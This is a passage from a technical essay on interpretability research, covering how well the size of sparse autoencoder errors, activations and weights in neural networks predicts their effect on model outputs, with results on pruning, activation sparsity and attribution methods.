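The list z holds the strength of every feature, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. There are many more features than dimensions. For example, each SAE in one widely used set for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features for 768 dimensions. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest, and a JumpReLU SAE removes every strength below a learned threshold. The average number of active features, called L0, is around 60 in many of the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied.

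Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + sparsity penalty

where the penalty discourages the SAE from using many features at once. The reconstruction error is e = x − SAE(x). Because training works directly to shorten e, it is natural to treat whatever remains as debris. It is often longer than it sounds, though. An error with 10% of the activation's squared length has 32% of its length, while changes of well under 1% flip ordinary image classifiers.

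The objective also treats all directions alike, however strongly later layers respond to them. Suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, as in many early SAEs, and a feature of true strength a is perpendicular to the others. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz by setting the reconstructed strength z to a − λ/2, or to zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 is reconstructed as 1.8, and a feature of strength 0.2 is lost. Losing the weak feature adds only 0.04 to the squared error. But if the output responds ten times as strongly, per unit, to the weak feature as to the strong one, both originally contributed equally to the output.

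A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared two SAEs on artificial data with known features, allowing each SAE fewer active features than the data required. The SAE with the correct features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE that blended correlated features had an error of only 2.73. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tested SAEs on artificial data, and one that captured about two thirds of the variance closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them, so the failure depends on the SAE's design.

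### Comparing the error with random noise of the same length

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the length of the error reliably indicated its effect. He ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens (16,000 sequences of 128) and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. He then repeated the run, this time replacing the residual stream with the original activation plus an isotropic random perturbation of the same length as the SAE's error.

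The reconstruction changed the next-token predictions more than the random perturbation did, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer. For small changes, KL divergence usually grows with the square of the change's length. If that held here, the reconstruction error changed the predictions about as much as a random perturbation 1.5 to 2.1 times as long would.

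Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect on the predictions, and stretching the reconstruction back to the original length made them slightly worse. The direction of the error was therefore responsible. He also tested whether errors at many tokens reinforce one another in a way that independent noise does not. When he replaced the activation of only one token, the reconstruction's KL divergence was still more than twice that of the noise.

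Individual tokens vary widely around these averages. For individual tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random perturbations of the same length as the SAE's error and compared their effects with the error's effect. Many reconstructions had about the same effect as a typical random perturbation, but many others had a far larger one. Tokens with a large gap between the two effects at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too. The gaps were no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

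The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention layer outputs, where the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Gurnee had expected this, because an attention output is only one of the many vectors added together to form the residual stream. Replacing the stream itself disturbs the sum of everything earlier layers have added.

### Why structured errors might do more damage

Gurnee called the errors pathological, but commenters on his results proposed a more favourable explanation, based on thresholds like those in the error-correction hypothesis for activation plateaus. They suggested that random noise changes each feature's reading too little for later layers to respond, but when an SAE misses a feature, that feature's reading falls by its full strength.

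On this view, the result might count in favour of SAEs. If an SAE has found roughly the right feature directions but gets the strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along those directions and ought to do more harm than noise. One commenter therefore predicted that slightly changing the strengths of the active features should change the output more than random noise of the same length. Gurnee replied that the theory also implies every reconstruction should be far worse than noise, whereas many were not.

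An SAE that misses important features would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from a harmful error whether the SAE is good or bad. Gurnee himself had raised a third possibility, that the comparison was unfair. If half of the dimensions have little effect on the model, about half of the squared length of isotropic noise falls in those dimensions.

### A fairer random baseline

Lee and Heimersheim tested this last possibility by changing the noise. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. To reflect this, they drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and perturbed along the difference between them. The perturbation's length still matched the SAE's error.

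Matching the noise's covariance to that of real activations can considerably change which dimensions the noise falls in. Suppose 100 of the 768 dimensions carry 90% of the variation in real activations. An isotropic perturbation puts 13% of its squared length into those dimensions, while a covariance-matched one puts 90% there.

With the matched noise, most of the excess disappeared. The average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with different numbers of active features, but the match was looser at other layers. Directions computed from the difference between two real activations gave similar results. Daniel Lee (2024), in a forum post on the same experiments, reports that the SAE's error did more damage than the matched noise at some layers and less at others, and that the reason was unclear. Engels and colleagues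 say the effect disappeared, which is a little too strong.

Lee and Heimersheim's correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their length. On average, they do about as much damage as a random step of the same length in the directions in which activations ordinarily vary. The original measurement still shows that isotropic noise of the same length changes the predictions far less than the SAE's error does. Finding that isotropic noise does little damage therefore doesn't establish that an error of the same size is harmless, because the effect depends on direction as well as norm.

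The correction also weakens the argument in favour of SAEs. The matched noise does similar damage, even though it contains no information about individual features beyond the covariance. Errors aligned with true features could still explain some of the results, especially for the tokens with very large gaps, but they are no longer needed to explain the average.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which show even more clearly that the length of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Dan Braun and colleagues developed these SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, by adding the KL divergence to the training objective or using it in place of the squared error. Their reconstructions tend to lie further from the original activation than those of ordinary SAEs but change the predictions much less, because ordinary SAE training penalizes an error only for its length. When Lee and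 Heimersheim extended the error vectors of end-to-end SAEs at layer 6, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

### What the error contains

If the error were noise, nothing about the activation should predict it. Engels and colleagues tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open language models. They collected about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map on 150,000 of them that predicts the error from the activation:

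e(x) ≈ Bx + c

On the remaining activations, the map predicted about half of the error vector. The score ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs and was lower for those with more features or more active features. A separate linear prediction of the error's squared norm scored higher, between 70% and 95%, which Engels and colleagues summarise as over 90%.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the score of about half is an average over the entries of the error vector, so an entry that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. The map may therefore predict more or less than half of the error's total variance.

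A simple model explains why the squared norm could be so predictable. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features that the SAE has missed, each either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ. If wᵢ is a feature's strength for the current token, either 0 or sᵢ, then

‖e‖² = Σ wᵢ² = Σ sᵢ wᵢ

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of readings, which a linear map can compute from the activation. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate.

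Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part of the error consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned, along with dense structure that a few features can't represent. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this part. If the SAEs only returned vectors that were too short, the predicted error would point along the activation, with a cosine of 1, but the cosine was about 0.5. The rest of the error, which they call nonlinear error, may come mostly from errors in how the SAE estimates features.

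Some of their results support this division. As the SAEs grew at a fixed L0, the linear part shrank, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Larger and smaller SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, so the contents of the two parts probably overlap.

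Even if the nonlinear part of the error is mostly an artefact of the SAE, it harms the model's predictions about as much for its size as the missing features do. Engels and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 9B by adding one part of the error at a time back to the reconstruction and measuring how much of the lost predictive accuracy returned. Each part restored an amount roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more.

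Here the norm was a reasonable guide to the effect, but the conditions were favourable. Both parts came from the same error at the same layer, so they were much more alike than an SAE error and isotropic noise are, and the results were averages over many tokens.

Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions fixed and used a slower, more accurate search to choose the active features and their strengths for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

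### Error nodes in circuits

Reconstruction errors matter most when researchers use SAEs to trace how a model reaches an answer. They describe the process as a circuit, a network of features with links that show how strongly each feature affects later ones. Because the features don't reconstruct activations exactly, researchers add an error node for each reconstruction, equal to the difference between the activation and its reconstruction.

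According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted their circuits, while removing those of attention and MLP outputs did less damage. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues investigated why in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to follow phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls" and not with the closer noun.

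Their measure m was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They scored an altered model C by its faithfulness:

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node replaced by its average over the dataset. A score of 1 means the altered model performs as well as M, and 0 means it does no better than ∅. The formula becomes unstable when the full model's confidence is low, because the denominator is close to zero. Kutsyk and colleagues therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which m(M) exceeded 4. This filtering lowered the measured faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53.

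They then replaced residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their averages.

| Change to the model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Error nodes averaged in all but the last two layers | 0.13 |
| The same, with the 25 most important features in layers 18 and 19 restored | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Error nodes averaged in layers 11 to 18 only | about 0.3 |

Restoring a feature means setting it to the strength it had before the error nodes were changed. Restoring only a few features brought back most of the performance, which suggests that the model uses information in the earlier errors to compute those features. One of them represents a plural subject, which is what the task requires. The evidence is not conclusive, because restoring a feature near the end of a computation can hide other routes that the errors influence.

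Averaging the error nodes in only a few neighbouring layers usually did much less damage. In the early layers, faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1. Someone who tested the errors a few layers at a time could easily conclude that they were unimportant, although together they were essential. This may be partly because other components can compensate for a small loss but not a large one.

Some of the errors carry information about the particular prompt. When Kutsyk and colleagues used error nodes from a prompt with the other form of the noun, such as "girl" instead of "girls", the model shifted towards the other form of the verb. The errors may also matter partly because removing them makes the activations abnormal, which causes later layers to break down.

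Error nodes also limit explanations that keep them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes circuits for an 18-layer model in which 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes. Those circuits used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that approximate what an MLP computes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested predictions of the effects of altering a model's features. Altering the features also changed the error, so predictions that kept the error at its old value were off by an average of about 0.27 logits, even when they used the exact new strengths of all the later features. Predictions that also used the updated error were almost perfect.

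### Whether SAEs skip short but important features

A commenter on the work of Kutsyk and colleagues suggested why SAEs might leave such useful information in the error. Some of a model's intermediate results may have a low norm and spread over several dimensions. An SAE would need several features to represent one of them, and doing so would reduce the squared error only slightly. Using those features to represent something with a larger norm would reduce it more. The training objective therefore leads the SAE to drop weak features, regardless of how later layers use them.

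*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) found a related bias between tokens. Standard SAEs devoted much of their capacity to tokens with high-norm activations. Of the 64,450 features in use in one SAE, only 13.4% mainly represented a direction, while most of the others responded to the activation's norm. This supports the idea that squared error makes an SAE favor vectors with a large norm, but it doesn't show that the verb circuit depends on the neglected features.

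The direct evidence is weaker. Hua suspected that the errors contain combinations of simpler features, such as "exactly one of these two statements is true", which would be rare and have small norms. He trained linear classifiers to detect various properties in Gemma 2 2B, and at first they worked better on the error than on the full activation. When he switched to a more reliable training method, they worked best on the full activation. The commenter proposed splitting the error as Engels and colleagues do and checking which part the verb circuit depends on. If it depends on the linear part, the missing information is more likely to be features that a better SAE could learn.

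## How well the size of an internal signal predicts its importance

Training a sparse autoencoder on squared error favours signals with a large norm, which can do harm if those signals aren't the ones that matter most to the output. Experiments on ordinary networks, with no attacker choosing the perturbation, provide only mixed evidence that the signals with the largest norms matter most.

### Two equally important features of very different size

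Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two independent questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether the number of inputs that were on among four others was odd or even. Each question had its own output, so both features played the same role in the task, and the networks answered both questions perfectly on new lists.

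Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations in the last layer before the outputs, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

If a feature has two equally common values whose average activations are a distance D apart, it contributes D²/4 to the variance. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means a 3.2-fold difference in distance. Because the outputs depend linearly on this layer, they must respond about three times as strongly, per unit of length, to the hard feature to give equally confident answers. An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports this. By moving activations along one feature's direction, they could flip the answer about that feature without changing the answer about the other, and flipping the hard feature's answer took a smaller change.

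The difference in variance can mislead anyone who uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few components to simplify activations or plot them. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two components in one of their networks, it still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were no better than guessing until they kept at least four. A plot of the first two components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Someone looking at that plot could reasonably conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

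Comparisons between networks have the same problem. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by their patterns of activation, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Training them on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute the hard feature in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions.

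Rarity lowers a feature's variance too. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks got both right. This is partly because a feature present in a share p of the inputs contributes p(1 − p)D² to the variance. With the same distance D, a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes 36% as much variance as one present in half of them, and a feature present in one input in a thousand contributes 0.4% as much.

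The bias sometimes favours hard features. ResNets that classified single coloured objects gave more variance to shape than to colour, even though they learned shape most slowly. Some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, also slightly favoured the hard feature. So we can't correct for the bias by assuming that small signals are always the complicated ones.

### Weak activations of single neurons

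People often describe a neuron by looking only at the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from those images. They set each neuron of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each validation image. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

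| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 |
| Bottom 50% | 22.5% | 0.45 |

The size of the neuron's activation helps predict its importance. The neuron matters about 17 times as much for an image in the top 0.2% of activations as for one in the bottom half. But weak activations are so common that images outside the top 10% account for over two thirds of the neuron's total effect. This total adds up absolute changes, including many tiny ones that might cancel out in the network's average accuracy, so it may overstate how much the network depends on weak activations.

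Weak activations can also mean something different from strong ones. One neuron near the end of the network responded strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most would miss the weaker response.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream are far larger than the rest at a few tokens, often including the first. These values, called massive activations, attract attention to the tokens where they occur, and they can be almost the same regardless of the input text. Models often depend on them, but they can dominate measurements while carrying little information about the text.

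Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what this does to variance explained, the usual score for an SAE. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, the first principal component alone held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Call this share w₁. Let U be the share of all variance that the SAE fails to explain, U₁ the unexplained share within the first component, and U_rest the unexplained share of everything else. The first component is perpendicular to the rest, so the squared errors add up:

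U = w₁ U₁ + (1 − w₁) U_rest

SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, which makes U₁ close to zero. Therefore

U_rest ≈ U / (1 − w₁)

For GPT-2, w₁ is 0.970, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 33. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the variance leaves 0.4% unexplained, so it misses about 33 × 0.4%, or 13%, of the variance outside the first component. Delisle and Tan measured 14.1% on test text, where w₁ was slightly lower.

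The factor is much larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, at about 890. Its SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33.0% of the variance outside the first component. Their error on total variance is a twelfth of the GPT-2 SAEs' error, but they miss more than twice as large a share of the variance outside the first component.

Massive activations also distort rankings of which SAE features matter most. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. They looked for the same features in SAEs trained from different random starting weights. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

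This happens because an SAE can build the first component from several features that each point only partly along it, if their other parts cancel. Suppose two features each have a cosine of 0.32 with the first component, and their remaining parts point in opposite directions. Together they can exactly rebuild a signal of length a. Removing one of them leaves an error of about 1.5a outside the first component. The model's loss rises mainly because the other feature's remaining part is no longer cancelled. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the first component caused 88 to 100% of the damage on average.

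As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error outside the first component by a third, and using the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 44% less than before. In the other models, the error outside the first component fell by only 0.8 to 4.9%.

The problem does not affect every SAE. For several published sets, the error outside the first component is only 2 to 5% higher than the total error, partly because some developers normalized the activations first. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces w₁ from 97% to 3%.

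### Large weights with little effect

The size of a network's weights can also mislead. In an MLP, each row of the last weight matrix produces one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied such rows in 22 models of text or DNA. In each model, they chose one row with unusually large outputs and the five other rows in the same layer with the largest weight norms. Their norm also accounts for the earlier MLP weights that feed into the row.

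Setting one of those five high-norm rows to zero typically raised the model's loss by only 0.11%. Removing the row with unusually large outputs changed the loss by anywhere from a 0.8% fall to a 699% rise, and in 19 of the 22 models its effect was larger than the median effect for the five high-norm rows.

The weight norm still has some use, because those five rows were runners-up. In 21 of the 22 models, the row with unusually large outputs also had the largest weight norm in its layer. The norm could therefore usually be used to find the right row, but not to predict well how much damage removing that row would do. Among the ten ordinary text generators, the correlation between the norm and the damage was close to zero, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

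In two models, Tzanakakis and colleagues removed 36 rows from one layer, covering the full range of output sizes. Among rows with ordinary outputs, removing those with larger outputs did no more damage than removing those with smaller ones. Output size helped to rank rows by damage only among those with unusually large outputs.

A large weight can have little effect when other parts of the network counteract it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines the direct connections between tokens, features and outputs in a one-layer transformer. For the token "IN", the largest connection to the next-token scores raises the score of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections usually keep that score so low that this one barely changes the next-token probabilities, with about a thousandth of the effect of the most effective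 connections from "IN". The researchers attribute such connections to interference, since thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream with only 256 dimensions.

Across the whole model, both helpful and harmful connections ranged from small to large. Ranking connections by their estimated effect on the output worked much better than ranking them by size. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and removing the lowest 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Size did sometimes predict importance. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections led to characters that usually occur in Chinese.

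In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) found a similar mismatch in a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The model mixes the results of earlier layers using learned weights that add up to 1, instead of summing them. In its MLP layers, the current state received 60% of the weight and the original token embeddings received 23%. Yet removing the embeddings lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.4, five times as much as removing the current state. Another source received about 9% of the weight, and removing it had almost no effect.

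Javadov tested one small model on 200 artificial prompts, so other models may behave differently. The mixing weight is also an incomplete measure of size because the model multiplies each weight by a vector, and a small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one.

### Measures that combine size with response

Kobayashi and colleagues made the same point about attention in 2020. An attention layer's output for one token is a weighted sum

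α₁ f(x₁) + α₂ f(x₂) + …

where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the layer takes from that token. Many researchers had interpreted the attention weights alone. Kobayashi and colleagues instead measured the norm of each complete term, αⱼ f(xⱼ). In BERT, an early transformer, the large attention weights on special marker tokens turned out to multiply very short vectors, so these tokens contributed little. The norm of the complete term is a better measure than the attention weight, although it still leaves out how strongly later layers respond to the result.

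The norm of a token's whole activation is harder to interpret. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) uses this norm at BERT's eighth layer to rank the words in a sentence by importance. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", "Canada" scored 21.40 and "of" scored 21.38. The question mark scored 10.9 in that sentence but 21.0 in "Who is the president of France?", where it scored slightly higher than "France". Such small and unstable differences are weak evidence of importance unless removing higher-scoring tokens also has larger effects.

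Pruning is a more practical test. It deletes some of a model's weights to make the model smaller, and the simplest method deletes the weights closest to zero. Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.1, x₁ = 50, w₂ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Deleting the smaller weight changes the neuron's output by 5, while deleting the larger one changes it by 1.

Such differences between inputs are common in language models. In models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions have values about 100 times the typical size, and setting those to zero badly damages the predictions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore score each weight by its own size times the norm of its input:

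score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Wanda, a method for pruning language models, scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input, measured on 128 samples of text. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights this way lowered its average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2%. Removing half by smallest absolute value alone lowered it to 46.9%.

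Other methods drop small activations while the model runs. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) introduced TEAL, which sets every activation with magnitude below a threshold to zero before each matrix multiplication. Skipping the weights that would have multiplied those activations made models up to 1.53 times as fast with 40% of activations dropped and up to 1.8 times as fast with 50% dropped.

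| Method and model | Share removed | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, LLaMA-7B | 50% of weights | 60.0% | 54.2% |
| Wanda, LLaMA-2-70B | 50% of weights | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| TEAL, Llama-3-8B | 40% of activation entries | 68.1% | 66.2% |
| TEAL, Llama-3-8B | 50% of activation entries | 68.1% | 63.4% |
| TEAL, Llama-3-8B | 65% of activation entries | 68.1% | 52.6% |
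| TEAL, Llama-3-70B | 50% of activation entries | 80.4% | 78.3% |

The two methods use different sets of tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. In both cases the larger model loses less accuracy.

The entries that TEAL drops are individually small but add up to a large perturbation. Liu and colleagues found that the entries of the vectors entering the attention and MLP layers roughly follow a normal distribution. The smallest half of the entries in such a vector holds about 7% of its squared length, so dropping them changes the vector by about 27% of its length.

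Models probably tolerate such a large change because TEAL picks entries by size, not by gradient, so dropping them acts more like random noise than like an attack. Dropping half of the entries turns the vector by about 15°, while the activation plateaus in GPT-2 extended to about 40° in random directions. That comparison is rough, because TEAL changes many activations in every layer. Dropping 65% of the entries removes about 41% of the vector's length, and by then accuracy has fallen sharply.

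Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small entry could still have a large effect if the weights that multiply it are large. They also found that dropping small entries at the first few tokens did much more damage than dropping them elsewhere, because those tokens receive a lot of attention. They therefore applied TEAL only to the second half of each text in some tests, and did not apply it to the prompt at all in others. The accuracies in the table are for models that ran partly without TEAL.

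Later methods outperform TEAL mainly when more of the entries are dropped. *TopK-Guided* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 57.9% for Llama-3-8B with 70% of the entries dropped, compared with 52.6% for TEAL, but the two methods are nearly equal when 50% are dropped. The method in *Prox* (2026), which estimates how much each channel inside the MLP matters, scored 73.3% on Qwen3-8B with 60% dropped, compared with 71.4% for TEAL. According to *SGA-Sparse* (2026), every training-free method tested lost more than ten points when it dropped 75% or 85% of the MLP entries. Training the models to work with fewer entries greatly reduced that loss.

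### Damage that an average can hide

Average loss on ordinary text is a poor test for signals that matter only occasionally. Suppose a model depends on a small signal for one token in 10,000, and removing the signal makes the correct token 150 times less likely there. The loss at that token rises by 5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. Removing 70% of the connections in the one-layer transformer raised the loss 20 times as much, so deleting the signal would look very safe.

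The tests also contain few unusual cases. Liu and colleagues measured the average loss on 128 samples of encyclopedia text, scoring 512 tokens in each, or 65,536 in total. A situation that arises once in 10,000 tokens would appear six or seven times, and one that arises once in a million would probably not appear at all.

The main evaluations in this field measure average loss on encyclopedia text and performance on standard tasks, including general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues used seven tasks, Liu and colleagues used six, and *ActTail* (2026), which describes a later method, follows the same pattern. None of these evaluations reports results separately for rare inputs or tests a particular behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. They are good evidence that someone who wants a faster model can drop many small entries, but weak evidence that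 a researcher studying a rare behaviour can ignore those entries.

The damage is uneven even among standard tasks. *RoShift* (2026) reports separate results for eleven tasks with TEAL dropping 60% of the entries in Llama-3.1-8B. On the three tasks that the full model found hardest, average accuracy fell from 39.6% to 25.9%, a drop of about a third. On the other eight, it fell from 73.0% to 63.8%, a drop of about an eighth. Guessing may explain part of this difference, since it keeps scores on multiple-choice questions from falling very far. *TopK-Guided* describes a case in which TEAL had a lower average loss than a rival method but answered fewer questions correctly, so average loss does not always identify the better method.

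Two studies that Lampinen and colleagues cite looked more directly for hidden damage. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning particularly harmed performance on rare exceptions within a category. Friedman and colleagues simplified a transformer by keeping only the top principal components of the vectors that attention uses to match tokens. The simplified model could still be accurate on data like its training data, but it failed on harder tests. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder tests may depend on more complex features, which explain less of the variance and so disappear first.

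## How to decide whether a small internal signal can be ignored

A pruned model's average accuracy cannot settle whether one particular signal is safe to ignore. For that, a researcher needs four things to be true:

1. The signal's norm is small compared with the activation that contains it.
2. The layers that read the signal respond only modestly per unit of its length.
3. Later layers do not amplify the resulting change.
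4. All of this holds on every input that matters.

If they are all true, the effect on the output is small, because for a small change

effect ≈ norm × gain of the layers that read the signal × later amplification

### What supports or defeats each premise

The norm is easy to measure, but averaging it over all tokens can make a large, rare signal look small. A signal of length 5 that appears on one token in 1,000 has an average length of only 0.005. It is safer to measure the norm only on the inputs where the signal is present.

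To show that the gain is modest, one has to measure it in the signal's own direction, because gain can vary with direction. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's tests, the effects of equally large rotations of an activation differed by a factor of up to about 70.

Amplification is hard to rule out one layer at a time, because a signal that has no effect on the next layer may still affect a much later one through the residual stream. The gain should therefore be measured over the whole path from the signal to the output. A Lipschitz bound would limit the gain in every direction at once, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

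The gain can also change between inputs. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same facts about which of three points were connected and changed only the question. The path question was whether a path led from A through B to C, and the link question was whether a direct link led from A to C. In the small model Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path question to the link question more than doubled one attention head's influence on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on another head went from −0.0145 to almost zero. A low gain on one task is therefore weak evidence that the gain will be low on another, even when the facts in the prompt are the same.

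### A long signal with little effect and a short one with more

Suppose two perpendicular signals both raise the margin of the correct answer.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 10 | 0.5 |
| Gain from signal to margin | 0.01 | 2 |
| Effect on margin | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Signal A is 20 times as long as signal B but has only a tenth of B's effect. A accounts for 99.75% of their combined squared length, so an approximation that keeps A and drops B has a squared error of only 0.25%, yet it loses 91% of their combined effect. If the margin is 0.8, removing B flips the answer, but removing A does not.

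Low-gain signals can matter when combined. Ten signals like A that push the same way have the same effect as B, so showing that each one is negligible does not justify dropping all ten.

### Whether adversarial directions say anything about ordinary signals

Adversarial examples show that some short vectors have large effects, but not that small signals usually matter. Attackers find those vectors by searching thousands of dimensions, whereas nobody searched for the output of a quiet attention head. If that output pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, its cosine with the gradient would typically be 0.036, so it would have about 1/28 of the largest effect possible for its length.

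But training is also a kind of search. Gradient descent adjusts both the component that produces a signal and the layers that use it to reduce the same loss, which can align them. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) explains that a layer's outputs can grow in proportion to its width n when its weights align with its inputs, but only in proportion to √n when the two are unrelated. For a width of 768, the difference is again a factor of about 28. That factor is an upper limit, and the paper uses this analysis to choose learning rates, not to study small signals.

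*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In each of four language models, the researchers found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's preference for the correct answer on true-or-false questions. They then measured how strongly 81 later parts responded to those neurons. From the weights alone, they computed how well the direction each neuron writes matches the direction each later part reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. This match predicted response strength fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the models.

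So alignment in the weights helps determine which signals have an effect. But Ahmad and colleagues started from unusually important neurons and chose later parts that promote or suppress words about truth, so their result does not show that a typical small signal is well aligned.

The two sides therefore need different measurements. Suppose the steepest gain at some point in a 768-dimensional network is 5. Signal B's gain of 2 then means its cosine with the gradient is 0.4, eleven times the typical random value, which would almost never happen by chance. To argue that training makes small signals important, someone would have to find cosines this large in a fair sample of small signals, and show that removing those signals does more damage than removing random ones of the same length. Dismissing a signal would require showing that its own gain is low on the relevant inputs, and that removing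 it along with other dismissed signals is still harmless.

The evidence is mixed. Lee and Heimersheim's covariance-matched noise did about as much damage on average as SAE errors, which suggests the errors have no special alignment. But Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues found SAE errors that carried information about whether a verb's subject was singular or plural.

### Gradient times activation

The test that takes the least compute is the linear estimate that Olmo and colleagues used. If δ is the change that would remove or replace the signal, the estimated effect on an output score M is ∇M · δ.

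One backward pass gives this estimate for every component. If the network is linear, the estimate's magnitude is exactly 0.1 for signal A and 1.0 for signal B.

The estimate fails when the response levels off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the signal lowers the output from 1 to 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with a smoother curve, where the true change is 0.993 but the local slope is only 0.034. Attention can saturate in the same way once nearly all its weight is on one token. *AtP* (2024) gives this as one reason gradient estimates miss important components. Another reason is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers.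 A small error in either effect can then be larger than their total.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the layers after the component. They measure it with a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

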